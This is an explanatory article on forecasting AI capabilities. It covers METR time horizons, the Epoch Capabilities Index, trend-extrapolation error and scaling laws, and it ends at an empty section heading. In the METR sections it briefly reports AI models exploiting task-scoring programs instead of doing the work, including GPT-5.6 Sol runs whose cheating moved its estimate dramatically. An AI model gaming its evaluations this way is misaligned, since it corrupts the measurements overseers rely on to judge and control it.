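# Forecasting AI by trend, simulation and reasoning, and the limits of extrapolation

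## Three ways to forecast AI, and the terms they share

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Companies, governments and researchers plan around these estimates. Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they use different methods. One question illustrates how the methods differ: when could an AI do a year-long software project alone?

A trend-fitter plots how long a software task each AI model of the past several years could complete, draws a line through the points, and finds when the line reaches a year of work. A modeller asks what produces those points. He writes equations for the computing power a company can buy, the number of its researchers and the help they get from AI, then runs them forward month by month until the simulated AI can complete a year-long project. Someone who reasons from first principles may set the trend aside and ask what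 skills the project requires, such as keeping track of decisions from months ago and learning from mistakes whose effects appear late. She then asks what it would take to train a machine in those skills, and treats the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation is enough.

*Extrapolation* extends a pattern fitted to past data beyond that data. A *simulation model* is a set of equations that computes future progress step by step from assumed inputs, and modellers usually run it many times with varied values. *Reasoning-based forecasting* works from an argument about causes, requirements and limits instead of relying mainly on a fitted trend. The argument can also rest on comparison. *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes using the average of three to five similar historical cases (a "reference class") as a baseline.

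Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, and reasoning from first principles for tasks it cannot do at all. Expert surveys and prediction markets also produce forecasts, but they collect opinions that people had to form by some mixture of the same methods.

Forecasts usually combine these methods. Forecasting a date from a trend requires a threshold that the data do not supply, so someone has to judge whether succeeding at half of all year-long tasks is enough or whether it should be nine in ten, and whether tidy test tasks can stand for a real project. A simulation needs values for quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how much faster research goes when AI does half the work. An argument about requirements gives a date only when someone adds an estimate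 of how fast the required resources are growing.

Forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors model has all of these ingredients. As CeSIA describes it, the model starts with an estimate of how much calculation the human brain performs, uses it to estimate how much is needed to train a comparable AI, and then works out when somebody could afford that much. The brain estimate is reasoning. The falling price of computing, which Cotra assumed would halve about every 2.5 years, is extrapolation. Her cap on spending, 1% of the largest economy's GDP, is a judgment based on past megaprojects. A newer example is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) present several simple extrapolations alongside a simulation, the AI Futures Model, and then give their own overall forecasts.

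### Compute, benchmarks and scales

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI. Forecasters count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. They measure speed in FLOP per second. Erdil estimates the brain's speed at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. A person lives through about a billion (10^9) seconds by the age of 30, so the brain's total by then is about 10^24 FLOP, which can be compared with the compute used to train an AI model.

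Algorithms also improve, so the same number of FLOP now produces more capability. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the capability achieved per unit of compute. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that triples its training compute and doubles its efficiency has six times the effective compute. This assumes that a better algorithm can substitute for more chips. Outsiders can estimate compute from chips and spending, but Sarma and colleagues warn that efficiency is hard to forecast, especially when companies keep their techniques secret.

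Ability itself is harder to measure than either. The usual measure is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When models reach nearly full marks, the benchmark is "saturated" and somebody writes a harder one, but scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this makes it impossible to draw a long trend line. Much of the forecasting in this field relies on two attempts to solve this problem.

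The first is the *time horizon*, which the nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that links task length to the chance of success. One way to write the curve is

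$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where *t* is the human time, β is the steepness and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%. If β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would lie about 2.3 halvings below the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two.

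The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs. An AI with a given 50% horizon may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For the opening question, a year-long project is therefore a hard case only if it can't be split this way.

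The other scale is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI's *Overview* of June 2026 describes as a combination of results from 41 benchmarks. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

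*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, meaning how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all of them together from the table of scores. The same gain in capability can raise scores by different amounts on two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A rise from ECI 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one.

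ECI has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it is meaningless to say that one model has twice the ECI of another, and forecasters talk about points gained per year. Equal gains in ECI may not be equal gains in ability, either. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increment as one from 115 to 130. That objection seems right, so a straight line in ECI doesn't prove that ability is growing at a constant rate.

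Time horizons are measured in hours, so doubling is meaningful. A quantity that takes the same time to double at every size grows *exponentially*, and that time is its *doubling time*. In symbols, h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T), where h₀ is the starting value and T is the doubling time. Suppose the 50% horizon is 16 hours and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Seven doublings take the horizon from 16 to 2,048 hours, so the trend-fitter forecasts that it will reach a working year after seven doubling times. An error of one month in the doubling time therefore shifts the forecast by seven months.

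Charts of such growth usually have a *logarithmic scale*, on which each doubling takes up the same height. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), and METR's measured trend has roughly this shape. The scale hides magnitudes, so the step from one hour to two looks the same as the step from 1,000 hours to 2,000.

Forecasters rarely give one number. The *median* is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, and an *interval* is a range with a probability attached. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes the forecast she made in January 2026 of the longest 50% horizon at the end of that year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Recent doublings might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15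 and an 80th of around 40, giving a 60% chance of landing between 15 and 40. The upper end is further from the median in hours, but both ends differ from it by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7, which is natural for a quantity that grows by doubling.

### What a forecast is a forecast of

Two people can use the same scale and method and still give dates decades apart because they have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when people have built the ability into widely used products or workflows. *Societal transformation onset* is when AI begins to have a measurable, large-scale effect on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

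For the year-long project, the first stage is one unreleased model finishing one such project in a laboratory. The second is ordinary software firms routinely handing such projects to AI models. The third would show up in employment and output statistics.

Sarma and colleagues note that computer scientists typically forecast the existence of a capability, while economists forecast its economic effects. So a researcher who expects human-level AI within a few years and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs for two decades may both be right. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Full automation requires firms to adopt the machines after someone builds them, but Sarma and colleagues also attribute part of such gaps to how the questions were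 framed.

Forecasters also have to estimate the time between stages. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming that past delays will hold for AI. Even the earliest stage can be hard to date, because a laboratory test may show that a system has a narrow skill without settling whether it has a broader one.

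### Three sources of error

A forecast that clearly names an event can still fail because the data are noisy, the model is wrong, or the process that produced the data has changed. Each problem needs a different remedy.

Noise is the most familiar kind of error. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom. That is about 3.6 doublings, half the number needed to reach the year-long project in the example above. Lee says the interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little to set an upper bound. Adding more tasks, and longer ones, reduces this error, and METR added some in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time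 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

More data alone won't fix a wrong model. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

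Smaller choices also affect the trend. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its regularization (a penalty that pulls fitted values away from extremes) lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. An error that is largest for the newest models changes the slope of the fitted line. The published interval reflects little of this error, because statisticians normally compute such intervals on the assumption that the formula is right.

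A pattern can also be real, well measured and correctly fitted, and still stop holding. For most of the period that today's trend lines cover, people did nearly all of the research that improved AI. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic's internal research and found in November 2026 that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. A line fitted to the earlier years could describe those years correctly and still underestimate this later progress. A chip shortage or a decision to halt training would make the same line an overestimate.

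Whether such a change counts as a new process or a wrong model depends on what the forecaster had written down. Lifland and colleagues' equations already included AI's contribution to AI research, but even in the most aggressive version of their forecast, which was less than three months old, they had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. The fault is probably in the equations or their input values.

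A forecaster may not be able to tell which kind of error she is facing while it is happening. In April 2026, Lee could not tell from the time-horizon chart whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. The evidence that at least one company really had sped up came from a different kind of work, an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic.

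## Fitting a trend and extending it

Extrapolating a trend takes four steps. The forecaster chooses a measure, takes its logarithm, fits a straight line to the past values and extends the line to the target. For METR's time horizon, the starting assumption is exponential growth, with a horizon of *H₀* on the starting date *t₀* and a doubling time of *D*:

$$H(t)=H_0\cdot 2^{(t-t_0)/D}$$

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the curve into a line:

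$$\log_2 H(t)=\log_2 H_0+\frac{t-t_0}{D}$$

The slope is 1/*D*, or one doubling every *D* days. To estimate it, the forecaster plots each record-holding model by its release date and finds the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. Rearranging the formula gives the wait until the horizon reaches a target:

$$t-t_0=D\cdot\log_2\frac{\text{target}}{H_0}$$

Fitting the logarithm of the horizon also gives a 20% error the same weight for every model. A fit to the hours themselves would depend almost entirely on the newest models, because a 20% error on a 12-hour horizon is 2.4 hours, more than the entire horizon of any model released before 2025.

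Forecasters also have to choose the type of curve. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, because the data showed no slowing and the early part of such a curve gives very little information about where it will level off. This is a good reason to start with an exponential, but not a way to predict when the trend will change.

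### From 12 hours to a working year

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 167 times as long, or about 7.4 doublings. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised set of test tasks and three doubling times, each fitted to data starting in a different year.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait from 12 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
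|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 4.0 years | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.6 years | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.8 years | November 2027 |

Changing only the starting year moves the forecast by more than two years. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* defends the faster recent rate by noting that the ECI also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, but it predicts that the fast rate will be temporary. It argues that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and could not keep multiplying it once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. If the 89-day rate lasts one more year and the 196-day rate then returns, the wait is about 2.75 years, close to the middle row of the table.

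The fitted trend depends on the choice of tasks as well as the choice of years. When METR revised its tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made the trend steeper. The original GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 5.7 doublings apart on the old tasks and 6.5 on the new ones.

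METR's January table also predates its March 2026 correction, so it somewhat overstates the growth between weak and strong models. The effect on the longer trends appears small. Using METR's results file with data up to April 2026, Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Those figures also reflect newer models, so they don't isolate the correction's effect. Poleg gives no updated figure for the years since 2024.

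An error in the starting horizon affects the forecast less than an error in the slope, because it shifts the forecast by the same number of doublings however distant the target is, while an error in *D* recurs with every doubling. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That adds three quarters of a doubling to the wait, or a little over three months at the 131-day rate. At the same rate, even the full 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, gives waits between 1.8 and 3.1 years.

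The same reasoning explains why doubling times can be more reliable than the horizons they are calculated from. If every human completion time were too high by the same factor, the whole line would move up and its slope would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error as large as the spread between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, in which case the error would vary with task length and could change the slope.

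The 131-day rate seems the easiest of the three to defend. It uses one set of tasks throughout, and Poleg's later figure is close to it. METR also published an interval for it of 107 to 161 days, which implies a wait of 2.2 to 3.3 years. The 89-day rate covers a shorter period and has no interval in METR's table. The 196-day rate covers the longest period, but METR had to combine old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models.

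Results from newer models can't easily settle the matter, because METR's tracker marks horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on the task set behind these numbers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warned that many readers overstate the precision of time horizons. The choice of target adds more uncertainty. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, so reaching 80% success on year-long tasks would take nearly 11 doublings, or almost four years at 131 days each. Whether success on such test tasks would carry over to real work is a separate question.

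### Why errors grow with distance

Extending a fitted line involves an unstated assumption about whether surprises last. In November 2025 the longest horizon in METR's table was about five hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, should have reached about seven and a half hours, but it reached 12. The worked example started again from 12 hours, which assumes that the jump is permanent. If it is temporary, the next models should fall back towards the old line. The two assumptions give dates about three months apart for reaching a horizon of one working year.

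Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue for treating surprises as permanent. They studied the cost of technologies, and their model is a *random walk with drift*:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

In this equation *y* is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift. Two things can then go wrong: new shocks arrive, and the estimate of the drift may have been off from the beginning. With *m* past yearly changes to learn from, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², is

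$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term in the bracket comes from new shocks and the second from the error in the drift. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate *K* from the same few data points. Taking square roots gives the typical size of the error in multiples of *K*:

| Past yearly changes (*m*) | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
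| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

For solar panels *K* is about 0.15, which means that the change in a typical year differs from the trend by roughly 15%. A 20-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 2.4 if it were based on 33 past changes, and by a factor of about eight if it were based on five. The two terms in the bracket are equal when τ equals *m*, so when a forecast covers a longer period than the data, error in the estimated slope is the larger problem.

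Farmer and Lafond tested this by *hindcasting*, which means making a forecast using only the data available at a past date, then checking it against what happened. They used 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes. Errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match these larger errors by assuming that shocks carry over, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Progress was slightly slower than the longest-range forecasts predicted.

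The test makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity. They chose which to remove using the full history, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. Their result is best read as evidence about how steadily technologies improve when they do improve.

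Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts of technology costs generally improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they could test well. That favours using METR's longer series, unless the trend really did change around 2024. Farmer and Lafond's data contain such breaks too, and their measured errors include those the breaks caused, but a general result about 53 technologies can't establish whether this particular break is real.

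The formula gives large errors for METR's series. The data since 2019 contain about seven yearly changes, and a four-year forecast from them has a typical error of about three times *K*. The data since 2023 contain only about three, and with three the formula's denominator is zero and the expected squared error is infinite. Using quarterly changes makes the expected squared error finite, because 12 changes are enough to estimate *K*, but it doesn't reduce the error in the estimated drift. In a random walk, that error depends on how many years the data span, not on how many models companies release in that time.

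Under a random walk, the slope is estimated differently: Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the drift uses only the first and last points, because the values between them cancel out. In METR's January table, the 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 took 986 days, or about 151 days each. Changing only the statistical model therefore lengthens the projected wait for a time horizon of one working year from 2.6 years to 3.1, although METR's individual measurements are so noisy that relying on two of them seems unwise.

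### Moore's law and Wright's law

The best-known successful extrapolation is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a cofounder of the chipmaker Intel, saw that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted this would continue. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The Indian Express says the law held for more than 50 years, which is fair for the exponential pattern but not for the original rate. Doubling every year from 1975 to 1985 would have produced a roughly thousandfold increase, whereas doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase.

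Extrapolation worked partly because progress was fast compared with the noise. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years, and *K* was 0.24. At that rate, the cost falls to about a twelfth in five years, while the basic formula gives a typical error of less than a factor of two. A forecaster could therefore miss the exact price and still correctly predict a large fall.

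It also helped that smaller transistors were faster, used less power and cost less per calculation, which gave customers a reason to buy each new generation. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned their investments around the expected schedule, which made the forecast partly self-fulfilling. METR's chart may have a similar influence. The Indian Express reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the curve rising.

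Moore's law uses time as its horizontal axis. Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, uses experience instead. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

$$C(X)=C_1X^{-b}$$

*C₁* is the cost of the first unit, *X* is the total number made so far, and *b* measures how quickly producers learn. If each doubling of *X* cuts the cost by 20%, *b* is about 0.32. If cumulative production grows by 50% a year, cost falls by about 12% a year, and a chart of cost against time looks like Moore's law. If that growth then drops to 10% a year, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by only about 3% a year, while a line fitted to the earlier chart still predicts 12%.

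This helps to explain why the two laws are hard to tell apart from past data. Farmer and Lafond cite an earlier comparison of several forecasting rules by Nagy and colleagues, in which the two laws roughly tied for first place. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) later developed a way to attach probabilities to forecasts from Wright's law as well. The difference between the laws matters in practice for AI because time does not cause progress. A calendar trend works while computing power, research effort and spending keep growing at their usual rates, and it gives no warning when one of them stops doing so.

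### Scaling laws and the prediction of GPT-4

Scaling laws bring Wright's approach to AI training by relating performance to inputs. The performance measure is usually *loss*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower loss means better prediction. A simple scaling law is

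$$L(C)=aC^{-b}+c$$

where *C* is training compute and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The constant *c* stands for the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Subtracting *c* and taking logarithms gives a straight line again, this time with compute on the horizontal axis.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the size of the model from the amount of training text. Their fitted formula was

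$$L(N,T)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{T^{0.28}}$$

with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and *T* training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of about 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used such a law to predict GPT-4's loss. Its researchers trained a series of smaller models with the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the simple formula above. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results from it, they predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code, and the prediction was very accurate. They had extrapolated across a factor of at least 10,000 in compute, which is more than 13 doublings, nearly twice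 as many as it takes to get from 12 hours to a working year.

OpenAI had advantages that someone extending METR's chart lacks. It could run experiments at chosen sizes while holding the method fixed, whereas nobody can train a small version of a model from 2028. Its measure averaged over so many tokens that chance hardly affected it. OpenAI also decided how much compute the final run would use. The scaling law didn't include dates, so turning it into a timeline requires a separate forecast of when somebody will buy the compute.

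Sarma and colleagues count the regularity of scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. Companies still track loss. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a history of its pretraining perplexity in November 2026 and proposed using it to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other.

An accurate forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model can do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. A small improvement in the average may come from better spelling of rare names or from better algebra. Many skills also depend on getting a long series of steps right, so a smooth improvement in accuracy per step looks like a sudden new ability. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, raising the success rate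 per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 0.6% to 37%.

Small models may provide no useful data about that change, because they all score near zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the flat part of the curve, where scores barely distinguish one model from another. Training after the main run further weakens the link between loss and task performance, since it can change how a model handles tasks without changing the loss that the scaling law predicted.

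OpenAI had mixed results when it tried to predict GPT-4's skills. It successfully predicted the pass rate on a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

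### Extending the ECI

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so a sudden jump on one has less effect on the total. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models' estimated capability rose in a roughly straight line over time. This is decent evidence for the trend, because the method's equations contain neither release dates nor compute, so the trend was not built in.

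A forecaster can therefore extend the ECI by adding a fixed number of points per year, without taking a logarithm. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024, compared with 16.4 since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, the first rate leads to 192 in August 2028 and the second to about 199. The seven-point gap equals half a year of progress at the slower rate.

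A score of 192 is hard to interpret. Under the slope implied by Epoch AI's ARC-AGI example, a model with that score would be expected to get above 99.9% on that benchmark, so the forecast is mostly about tests that nobody has written yet. Ho and colleagues tried to make such numbers easier to interpret by converting capability into time horizons. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon using about 60% of the models that appear in both datasets, and it explained 85% of the variation in the rest. The best models gained 0.55 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) in the paper's own units, which differ from ECI points. The fitted line converts this to a horizon that doubles about every four months.

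Ho and colleagues extended both lines to October 2028 and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. This forecast applies one extrapolation to the result of another. The capability trend has to continue, and a conversion fitted to models with horizons of a few hours at most has to hold for tasks that last months.

Epoch AI's steady trend may also hide faster progress inside companies. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9 on the company's internal benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in an earlier document, and METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR also cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent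 acceleration comes from the choice of baseline years.

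## From benchmark trend to real work

A forecast built on METR's time horizons predicts when AI will succeed at METR's test tasks. It applies to ordinary work only if the horizon summarizes the test results well and the tasks resemble that work. Statisticians can check the summary because METR publishes its data. Evidence on whether the tasks resemble ordinary work was mostly indirect until September 2026, when OpenAI began publishing success rates on its own researchers' tasks.

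### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's task set of January 2026 contains 228 tasks in 79 families of related problems. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. According to Fithian and his coauthor Drew Nguyen, software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

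METR then connects the AI to a program that gives it tools and manages its steps, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI earned a pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits its logistic curve to the successes and failures. The same curve can be written as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

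The left side is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the right, α measures the AI's ability, and the steepness β is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time *t* doubles.

Suppose the fit gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with *t* in minutes. A 50% chance of success means log-odds of zero. The curve reaches zero when log₂ *t* is 7, so the 50% horizon is 128 minutes. An 80% chance means log-odds of about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. The same curve gives a 24% chance of success on an eight-hour task. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that nine versions of one problem don't count as nine independent pieces of evidence.

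### Running out of difficult tasks

Lee's example of an ordinary benchmark that has saturated is MMLU, a set of questions on subjects from history to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores can't go much above 93%. The remaining differences between models are small enough to be noise.

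METR's measure has no maximum, so it saturates differently. Once an AI solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond all the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR added long tasks in January 2026, but it still had only 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the longest took people only about 30 hours.

A simplified example shows how unstable the result becomes. If β stays at 0.6 and the test includes ten tasks of about 16 hours each, an AI that solves six of them has a 50% horizon of 26 hours. Solving eight raises the horizon to 79 hours, and solving nine raises it to about 200. In practice the shorter tasks also affect the fit, but the estimate is still sensitive to small changes. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6,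 then about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20.

Cheating adds to the problem, because reviewers' decisions about a few long runs can affect the estimate as much as the AI's ability does. In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is over four and a half doublings above the lowest, so at a doubling time of 131 days, the choice between them shifts a forecast by about 20 months.

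The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but Lee estimates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt it. METR did release a new task set in November 2026, and Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is a third-hand account of METR's result. It suggests that the longer tasks have partly restored METR's ability to measure the best models, though with less direct evidence of how long the tasks take people.

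### A more flexible curve

In place of METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, Fithian and Nguyen's October 2026 study required only that longer tasks can't be easier on average. Their simpler model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where *f* is a smooth curve that can bend but never fall. All the AIs share the same *f*, so it works as a conversion table from human time to difficulty for AI.

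Their fuller model also gives each task its own difficulty, which is the value expected from the task's length plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. Two one-hour tasks can then differ in difficulty, and all the tasks in a family can be harder than their lengths suggest. The model also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs. Fithian and Nguyen found that in 83% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if METR's fitted success probabilities were right and the runs were independent. Running an AI many times on the same task therefore adds much less information than running it on new tasks.

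Fithian and Nguyen divided the task families into five groups, then repeatedly fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They compared their two models with a version of METR's method that has the same β for every AI, because that version had already predicted better than METR's original. Both new models did better on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual AIs the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

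The estimates changed most for AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period, because task difficulty in that range barely rises with the time humans need. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's published 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

The exponential trend also holds up, and Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute it. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates in the fit. They also plotted the ability scores from their fuller model without converting them into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with a squared correlation of 0.996, and visibly better than the fuller model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability on its tasks more reliably than it measures horizons in hours.

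Even if ability keeps rising steadily, forecasting when AI will complete year-long projects requires knowing how much ability a 2,000-hour task demands, and no task in the data was longer than about 30 hours. Beyond that length, difficulty could level off again, and AI would then complete year-long projects sooner than the straight line implies. Difficulty could also rise more steeply. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason in advance to expect the nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty to continue.

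### Objections to the tasks and the human times

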